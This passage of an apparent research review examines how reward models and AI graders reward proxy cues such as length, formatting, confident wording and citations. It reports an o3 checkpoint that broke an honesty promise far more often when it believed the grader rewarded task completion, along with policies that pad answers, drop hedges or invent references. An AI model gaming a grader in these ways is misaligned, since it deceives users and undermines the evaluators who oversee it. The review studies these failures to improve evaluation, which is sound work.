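Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Suppose one of two variables, A and B, causes the other, but nobody knows which, and we want a scoring rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists under a mild assumption. If B causes A, no rule will work, because changing A doesn't affect B. Anyone with a reliable method for designing good incentives could therefore use it to discover the direction of every causal link. Observational data alone usually can't settle those directions, so such a method needs causal knowledge from another source, such as experiments.

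Their framework assumes that people know the scoring rule and respond to it. Training can adapt a policy to its reward even if the policy has no information about that reward. But some models seem to respond to what they believe about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They finetuned copies of each version on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, then gave them a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

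A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A model like the late version might exploit a cue because it believes the grader rewards that cue, without first finding the cue by chance in training.

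### When rewarding a proxy brings real improvement

A cue that doesn't cause quality may still be worth rewarding if it is hard to improve the cue without improving quality. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) discusses recommendation letters for PhD applicants. A letter doesn't make anyone a better researcher, but applicants can't easily alter their letters, so the easiest way to get a stronger one may be to do better research. Similarly, passing hidden software tests doesn't make a program correct, but if a coding agent can't see or edit the tests, writing a correct program may be the easiest way to pass them.

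Even a reward for length can bring some improvement if each further unit of the same kind of change takes more effort than the last. Padding took up all the available effort in the earlier case because adding more never got harder. Suppose instead that the effort grows as the square of the change. If quality still takes five times as much effort as the same amount of padding, one sixth of the added length comes from quality under the best response. If the two take equal effort, half of it does. The objection is therefore right that gaming and improvement often come together, but a developer can't assume a favourable mix. Compliments and confident wording take about as little effort to produce as padding.

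Bechavod and colleagues give another reason to tolerate some gaming, which is that it can expose bad cues. Suppose a university finds that school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict students' success, so it gives weight to both in its admissions formula. Families start renting expensive cars for the visit day. Cars then stop predicting success, and the university drops them from the formula the following year. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, repeated refitting of this kind identifies the features that actually affect the outcome.

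This works because the university eventually sees how its students do. A developer who refits a reward model usually sees only more human approval judgments. If the raters like long answers, their new comparisons will support the length bonus again. Even if the raters judge quality perfectly, when they see only new responses, the longer response in the evenly padded pool will still be better 75% of the time. Refitting would have a better chance if raters also compared new responses with old ones, though reducing the weight on length could then lead training to exploit another cue.

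### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a cue that spread through several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, because the words appeared mostly in metaphors and did no obvious harm.

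The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and the company found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The personality's instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI also suspected the training. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word, since an output that mentions a goblin may be more playful in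 other ways too. That would also explain why the reward came to favour such outputs. Counting goblins might have been a tolerable way to pick out playful responses from an existing pool, but a policy can add a goblin to almost any response, whether or not it is playful.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful responses, some of which contained creature words, so the model used those words more often. Some of the model's responses then became examples for finetuning, which made the words more common still. The finetuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

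OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex for the model to avoid mentioning them.

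## Response length and formatting

People tend to rate longer AI responses higher, even when nobody has asked them to judge length. Some of the best evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023 from online workers in 35 countries. Participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, helpfulness, creativity and safety, then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

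Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 models. They compared only answers that the same person had rated in the same conversation, so generous raters and easy questions could not distort the result. They measured twelve features of each text and estimated the effect of each feature while holding constant the other eleven, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

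Length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with ratings 1.93 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. For comparison, the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the association with length persisted, at 1.84 points.

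The opening survey did not mention length, formatting or refusals. When participants later explained a choice, their reasons matched how factual or helpful they had found the answer and had little to do with its measured length. But they found longer answers somewhat more factual, and answers with lists somewhat more helpful, so someone trying to reward factuality can end up rewarding length.

We can't tell from these ratings whether people were rewarding information or padding, because the study didn't test the effect of lengthening an answer and nobody checked the facts. The study measured how informative a text was by counting numbers and capitalized words per 100 words, which had almost no relation to how factual people found the text. The apparent effect of length may therefore reflect information that this measure missed.

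Many of the answers may also have been too short, since the median was only 57 words. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the software that classified the comments missed many indirect requests.

### How training and grading came to favour length

An evaluator that learns from such choices can pass the preference for longer answers on to a policy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on three kinds of preference data: human choices between answers to general questions, votes on technical forum posts, and synthetic conversations. Responses became longer in all three cases. On the general questions, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

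The scores from the reward models rose too. To measure how much of the rise came from length, the researchers sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared scores before and after training within each group. Only 2% of the gain remained on the general questions, 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical posts, and the rest came from writing longer responses.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers nothing but length:

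R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

One reward formula scores a response only by how close its length is to a target. If the target is 156 tokens, a 156-token response scores 1 and a 78-token response scores 0.5, whatever they contain. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on three datasets. Policies trained on the real reward models beat it 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

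The judges in these contests were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may have favoured length themselves. But that can't fully explain the results, because on the general questions, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though it gave longer answers than the formula did. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for moving too far from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target. They also accept that rewarding length may be legitimate when it brings more information.

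AI graders of the same period could be easily fooled by repetition. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. An answer with five items now had ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

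### Information and padding

The repetitive-list test uses a counterfactual edit, a rewrite that changes one cue and is meant to leave everything else the same. It can show that a grader rewards padding. But a grader that favored short answers regardless of quality would pass, so a good test also needs cases where the longer answer is better.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested graders on both kinds of pairs. In 50 padded pairs, one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased grader should call a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other broke off early. The table gives the results for five graders from 2024 and 2025. The score is the share of padded pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

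| Grader | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

All five models chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. So all five could recognize missing content, but only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so without also rewarding filler.

Other recent results seem to conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 graders on a standard benchmark and found almost no verbosity bias in any of them, though it warns against generalizing beyond that set-up. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four graders compare AI summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. When they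 held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the typical length gap shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won 57%.

I expect a sensible reader to prefer many of those longer summaries too, because an extra 13 words can leave room for another fact from the article.

Equalizing length removes such facts along with any filler, so the drop from 74% to 57% measures how much the verdicts depended on length but not whether that dependence was a mistake. Length-controlled win rates, which adjust for length statistically, have the same limitation.

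*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that splits an answer's win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. According to that analysis, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. But it measures information by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the text is to predict, and an irrelevant or false detail can be just as hard to predict as a useful one.

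### Overcorrection

Developers have tried to stop reward models from favouring length, and some developers seem to have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For each question, they collected three responses from a small language model: a concise correct one, an incorrect one of about the same length, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one. The verbose responses averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise correct ones.

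The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct response above the incorrect one. The incorrect response is the same in both columns, so a model whose scores didn't depend on length would have the same rate in both.

| Reward model | Correct response is concise | Correct response is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
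| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% is the best result in the right-hand column, but it reflects a preference for long responses rather than mathematical ability. The correct responses in that column were the longer ones, and when the lengths were similar, the model did no better than chance. If the wrong answers had been longer instead, DeBERTa would presumably have chosen those.

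The developers of the four newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbosity, but all four models did worse when the correct response was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong answer 44% of the time in that case, up from 19%.

This is overcorrection, in which removing a bias discards useful information or reverses the bias. It is reasonable to prefer a concise correct answer to a rambling correct one. Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer one point more than a wrong one. A penalty of 0.2 points for rambling would rank the concise correct answer first and still keep the rambling one above every wrong answer. A penalty of 1.5 points would rank a concise wrong answer above a rambling correct one. Some of the penalty may still be deserved, since the small model that wrote the verbose versions could have made the explanation less clear while lengthening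 it.

The same newer models still tend to score longer responses higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Their correlations between score and length range from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. A developer who saw only those correlations might conclude that the models were still too biased toward long responses and penalize length further, which would make the mathematics results worse. Fein and colleagues' correction, which removes a length signal from a model's activations, narrowed the gaps in mathematics but slightly raised all four correlations.

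Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that it is a mistake to treat length the same way for every prompt. They trained reward models on human choices between answers to general questions and compared an ordinary model with two existing corrections. One balances the training data so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones. The other, called Odin, learns separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score. Their own method, ALBM, keeps both scores and learns from the prompt how much length should count.

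| Method | Agreement with people | Failures when people chose the longer answer | Failures when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both existing corrections lowered agreement with people and more than doubled the failures in the middle column. Bu and colleagues call the pairs in that column "length-sensitive" and treat them as cases that need longer answers. But they selected these pairs because the longer answer won, without checking what the prompt needed. A model that always picked the longer answer would never fail on these pairs, and a coin toss would fail on half of them. Any method that stops a reward model from using length will therefore raise this failure rate, even if every long answer in the data is padded.

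The fall in overall agreement is also ambiguous, because agreement measures how well an evaluator matches what people approved of. If people chose some long answers only because they looked thorough, a better evaluator should disagree with those choices.

Training policies on these reward models gives somewhat better evidence. The policy that used balanced data wrote answers less than half as long as those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, and shorter than before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's answers in 45% of comparisons and the shorter answers in 25%. Padding had barely affected GPT-4o's judgments in Soumik's test, so the short answers had probably lost something useful. ALBM's policy won 37% of its comparisons and lost 28%. However, ALBM learns when to count length from human choices, and people may like long answers that don't help them.

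### Formatting

Formatting raises the same problem, and graders react to it more strongly than people do. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 human votes between chatbot answers. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the winning answers and 4.5% of the losing ones. In a separate set of verdicts by GPT-4, bold text appeared in 43% of the winners and 17% of the losers. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

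Winning answers may have been better in other ways, so the researchers also compared formatted answers with copies that had one kind of formatting removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in about 90% of pairs, the one with emojis in 87% and the one with lists in 76%. Readers lose very little when an emoji is removed, but removing the structure of a list can leave a clumsy paragraph, so some of the preference for lists may be justified.

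Soumik compared answers formatted in Markdown, with headings, bullets and bold text, with plain prose versions of the same answers. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five AI graders chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Soumik concludes that the graders are biased and that the formatting offers no real gain in readability. The gap between most of the graders and the people is large, but two people's preferences are weak evidence about readability. A direct test would check whether formatting helps readers find a fact faster or make fewer mistakes when following instructions.

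Very little data can create a formatting bias in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was labeled better. When pairs with lists made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs with bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

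The fitting procedure helps explain why so few examples were enough. When two responses have the same content, the reward model can reduce its loss only by rewarding the formatting. The researchers had also deleted any examples in which a formatted response was rejected, so nothing in the data penalized formatting. In ordinary data, the same number of biased pairs might have less effect.

Deleting formatted examples isn't a good remedy either. When Zhang and colleagues removed both bold text and lists from the training data, they lost 57% of the pairs. The resulting reward model had almost no formatting bias, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71% to 64%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the smaller dataset. A reward model trained without lists also can't learn when a list is useful.

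### When length and layout are legitimate cues

Length and layout are legitimate cues when the user asks for them, as with the table of phone plans. The request can also be implicit, as when someone asks how to change a bicycle tyre and needs steps to follow while working. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes a prompt for labelling whether a query explicitly or implicitly calls for a list and, separately, whether each response is one. With these labels, a developer can check whether an evaluator rewards lists only when the query calls for them.

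A user's earlier requests can also indicate what length they prefer. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in previous conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The relative importance people gave to qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict this. If preferences about length follow a bell curve, they varied enough that about one participant in eleven would rate shorter answers higher, other things being equal. An evaluator serves those users by rewarding brevity for them, not by applying the average preference to everyone.

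If the user hasn't asked for a particular length or format, an evaluator should reward what the words and layout contribute. A small penalty for filler is legitimate because filler takes time to read, but the penalty should never outweigh a correct answer. The evaluator should reward layout when it makes the content easier to use, for example by lining up figures the reader has to compare. Bolding random phrases doesn't make the content easier to use, even if people like how it looks.

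## Confident wording

An AI system can make an answer sound better just by deleting the word "probably", which takes even less effort than padding. But an evaluator can't simply penalize or ignore hedges the way it can padding, because a hedge can carry information the reader needs.

### Three meanings of confidence

Suppose an AI system tells a user that a bridge opened in 1932. "Confidence" can refer to three different things:

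- The actual probability of being right is how often answers like this one turn out to be correct.
- Stated confidence is what the system reports about that probability, either as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("I think").
- Assertive tone is how forceful the wording sounds, as in "It definitely opened in 1932."

A model's internal numbers can be a better guide to how likely it is to be right than anything it writes. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model computed for each option matched its accuracy best, followed in order by how often it repeated an answer when asked again, its hedging phrases, and the percentages it stated.

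Readers also interpret a hedge as a range of probabilities rather than one number. When Terranova and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase suggested, English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In this example, three systems each answer 100 questions and get 75 right:

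| System | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers, 60% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 |
| B | 90% on all 100 | 75 |
| C | 75% on all 100 | 75 |

A and C are calibrated, while B is overconfident by 15 points. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. It is 0 for A and C and 0.15 for B.

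C's confidence is accurate on average, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A user with time to check 50 answers would catch 20 of A's 25 mistakes by checking the less confident half. With B or C, the user would catch about half of the mistakes. Confidence is therefore a legitimate cue only to the extent that it is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones.

In practice, confident wording is only a weak sign that an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a grader that can't check facts would be right somewhat more often if it preferred unhedged answers. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Given one correct and one wrong answer at random, a grader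 relying on hedging would identify the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

Even this weak evidence would disappear if a developer rewarded confident wording in training, because a policy could drop the hedges from every answer, including the wrong ones.

### The order an evaluator should prefer

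Fein and colleagues set out how an evaluator that is able to do a task should rank four versions of an answer:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

The middle step is the least controversial, since it puts correctness ahead of tone.

Whether a hedge on a wrong answer protects the reader, as the last step assumes, depends on which answers the system hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI system's moves in a joint task. When the researchers hedged only wrong moves, people were better at telling wrong moves from correct ones. They accepted 74% of correct moves, not significantly different from the 79% accepted without hedges. When the system chose when to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct moves, and hedging had no significant effect on what people accepted.

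The first step is harder to defend. A direct correct answer is more useful than a hedged one because the reader doesn't have to check it. But if the system has only a 60% chance of being right about the bridge, hedging is the honest choice, and the ordering still ranks a confident guess above a hedged answer if 1932 happens to be correct.

The ordering can still reward honesty over many answers. Let a be the reward that a direct answer gains over a hedged one when it is right, and b the reward it loses when it is wrong. If the probability of being right is p, being direct earns more on average when

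p × a > (1 − p) × b, which means p > b/(a + b)

If the four versions earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, then a and b are both 1, and the policy does better by hedging whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. If they earn 10, 9, 4 and 0 points, b is 4 and the threshold rises to 80%. A policy with a 60% chance of being right about the bridge does better by answering directly under the first set of rewards, but by hedging under the second. A developer who wants honest hedging has to choose the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

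If an evaluator prefers direct answers even when they are wrong, b is negative. Being direct then gets a higher reward than hedging at every value of p, so a policy never gains by hedging, however unsure it is.

The ordering only makes sense for questions with a settled answer. In a weather forecast, "likely" is part of the content, and removing it would make the forecast wrong. The ordering also leaves out clarifying questions, which may be the best response when a request is unclear. When a key detail was missing, the models in Sadi and colleagues' study asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Of the 471 answers they gave to the other prompts, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

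### Reward models penalize hedges

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score to two copies of the same response, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. Reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the benchmark listed the original response as good or bad. Leng and colleagues also found that language models stated high confidence much more often after training on human preferences than before.

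They describe ordinary reinforcement learning as making calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For their Llama model, calibration error fell in nine of twelve tests. Accuracy rose in all nine, so higher confidence was partly justified.

Their main remedy was to finetune the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response in each pair and low confidence on the worse one. This reduced calibration error. But the labels came from preference data, so the method rewards confidence in the preferred response even when that response is incorrect.

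Fein and colleagues tested hedging phrases instead of scores. They placed either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the same answer. They used five reward models and four benchmarks covering school mathematics, academic knowledge, factual questions with plausible wrong answers, and a mixture of reasoning tasks. The table averages the results over the four benchmarks.

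| Reward model | Preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one | Preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 40% | 9 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 31 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27 points |

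All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. With that preference, a policy never gains by hedging. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. (The paper's text gives this as 22.6%, but its results for each model are in points.) DeBERTa lost the least, mainly because its accuracy was already close to chance.

The ordering allows a small penalty for hedging a correct answer. But in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the penalty was large enough that the reward model preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged correct one more than half the time.

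A preference for directness would be reasonable if it appeared mainly on questions the reward model could answer. To check whether it did, Fein and colleagues separated the questions where each model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those where it didn't. On the academic questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's preference barely depended on whether it had ranked the answers correctly. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.8% of the time when it had and 98.7% of the time when it hadn't.

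AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on the factual questions with plausible wrong answers, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%. This was also the only combination of model and benchmark in which the reward model usually preferred the hedged wrong answer (62.6% of the time). So a reward model can respond sensibly to hedges, though this one did not on the other three benchmarks.

The experiment used one rather strong hedge on short questions with known answers, so a milder phrase in a long response might draw a smaller penalty. Fein and colleagues could reduce the penalty by removing a hedging signal from the models' activations.

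### AI graders disagree with one another

Some AI graders penalized hedges even when they were given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five graders a question, a reference answer and a response to mark as correct or incorrect. Hedging GPT-4's correct responses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in grading them from 92.7% to 73.7%, and Llama-3-8B's from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, as its accuracy rose slightly from 86.5% to 88.5%.

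This bias can reverse a ranking. In another test from the same study, a Llama grader preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, that figure fell to 22.8%.

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), graders of job-interview answers gave hedged answers an average score of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28.

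More recent graders seem much better at choosing correct answers over confident ones. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reworded correct answers to sound uncertain and wrong ones to sound definite. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Fein and colleagues' reward models averaged between 28% and 53% on the same kind of comparison.

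The gap probably has several causes. The graders could reason before giving a verdict, whereas these reward models output a score directly. Yin and colleagues also drew their questions from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark about common misconceptions, and recent models may already have learned many of the answers. They don't report how accurate the graders were before the rewording, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors the rewording caused.

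Their test also leaves out comparisons between two wrong answers. A grader could get 99% on it and still score a direct wrong answer above a hedged one, and a policy trained on its scores might then learn never to hedge.

The effect of emphatic wording is less clear. In the 2024 study, most graders favoured plain statements, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones. But in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate sound more assertive moved verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt, by at most 2 points under one alternative prompt, and by 8 to 14 points under another. The results may conflict because the 2024 study inserted stock phrases, which produced sentences such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". A grader might reasonably penalise that sentence for its style.

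### People rely on tone when they can't check the answer

The evidence on human raters also appears to conflict. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people who compared responses for preference datasets were biased against hedges but slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text. A reward model's average scores followed the same order, at 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. In the 2024 grader study, however, nine people marked plain and emphatic answers with 87.3% accuracy and hedged ones with 87.0%.

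Those nine people had little reason to pay attention to tone because they had reference answers, which most users and many annotators don't have. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors had relatively little weight in people's overall ratings. According to Chen and colleagues, it also found that people overestimated how factual assertive responses were.

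Giving annotators reference answers should therefore make them less likely to reward confident mistakes, at least on questions that have a reference answer.

### Users who want direct answers

Someone who asks when a bridge opened may reasonably be annoyed by a paragraph of caveats. The required ordering allows for this by ranking a direct, correct answer first. The objection to caveats is strongest when a system hedges every answer, because the user then can't tell from the warnings which answers to check. An evaluator should penalize such warnings as filler.

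A user who prefers direct answers may still want them to be correct, and may assume that the system would mention any serious doubt. In the survey that Chen and colleagues analysed, people rated helpfulness and factuality as the most important qualities, averaging 89.6 and 88.7 out of 100.

Users can also ask for a best guess without caveats. An evaluator should then accept an unhedged answer, because the user already knows it is a guess.

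In other cases the most useful hedge is specific, such as "It opened in 1932, but I'm not sure of the month." Under the honesty rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an AI grader assesses whether a response's confidence matches its correctness, and precisely expressed uncertainty is grouped with confident, correct answers. This is a legitimate use of the cue, but it works only if the grader can tell whether the answer is correct. A grader that can't should leave tone out of a training reward.

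## Citations and references

When a grader can't tell whether a bridge opened in 1932, an answer's confident wording is little evidence that the date is right. A citation is potentially more useful because it identifies a source the grader could check. But many graders read only the answer, and a policy can invent a reference almost as easily as it can remove a hedge such as "probably".

### Four properties of a citation

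Suppose an answer reads "The bridge opened in 1932 [3]", and entry 3 in its reference list is a history of the city's bridges. An evaluator could ask four separate questions about this citation:

| Property | Question | What the evaluator must open |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Does the answer contain a citation? | Only the answer |
| Existence | Is there such a book? | A catalogue or the web |
| Support | Does the book give 1932 as the opening date? | The book itself |
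| Standing | Is the book reliable and still current? | A record of corrections, retractions and newer editions |

The last three are relevant to quality. The mark "[3]" gives the reader something to check, but it doesn't make the date more likely to be right.

**Existence.** *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that research on citations usually examines whether a source supports a claim, rather than the more basic question of whether the source exists. Even existence is hard to check. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked up AI-generated citations in scholarly and legal databases. The results matched a person's labels for only 46% of a sample of 50 citations. Adding a language model that could search the web raised this to 96%, though calling every citation real would have matched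 88%. On a second sample with more fabrications, the combined system matched 72%, while calling every citation real would have matched 55%.

Errors in checking references can also create false alarms. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in surveys of AI research were phantoms. A second audit, based on the reference lists in the papers' source files, put the rate at about 0.14%.

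To check whether a source supports a claim, an evaluator has to find the relevant passage, and a search snippet is often not enough. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested AI models with search tools on facts that had recently changed. When the models opened no page, 6.4% of their graded answers cited a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 2.3% when they cited a page they had opened. In another test, one model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was in its prompt. These models were answering questions, but a grader that reads only snippets lacks the same information.

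A source can exist and support the claim but be out of date. When Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, it answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier.

An evaluator can't always tell from a cited document whether it is still in force, so it needs a record of which documents have been replaced. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI graders could make this judgment. With a correct record, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. But an incomplete record can be worse than none. When the researchers deleted some of the links to replacements, the graders recognized markedly fewer of the affected documents as replaced than they did from the texts alone.

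### What people reward

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes from a public website of the same name. Visitors put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems that could search the web, then voted for the response they preferred. In a Bradley-Terry model that included features of the responses, the coefficient for the number of citations was 0.21, which means that responses with more citations tended to win.

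To test whether the citations had to be relevant, the researchers examined about 800 conversations more closely. They used a language model to split each response into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. When two responses are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in either kind of citation, on the study's normalized scale, raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

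The simplest explanation is that visitors liked to see citations and rarely checked them. But the estimates from 800 conversations are rough, and the votes show only a correlation. A response that cites many loosely related pages may also cover more material, which people could like regardless of the citations.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers chose between AI responses to scientific questions and could open the cited sources. Their regression controlled for each response's length and amount of unique content, and for differences between models, subjects and types of question.

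They measured both the total number of citations and their diversity. If pᵢ is the share of a response's citations that go to source i, then

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four citations have a diversity of 2 if each is to a different paper, and 0 if all are to the same paper. Eight citations, two to each of four papers, also have a diversity of 2.

The researchers then gave the same pairs to four AI graders, in both orders. They prompted the graders to consider whether a response used citations appropriately, but the graders couldn't open the sources. The table shows by how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changed when its lead in diversity or number of citations grew by one standard deviation.

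| Judge | More diverse citations | More citations in total |
|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

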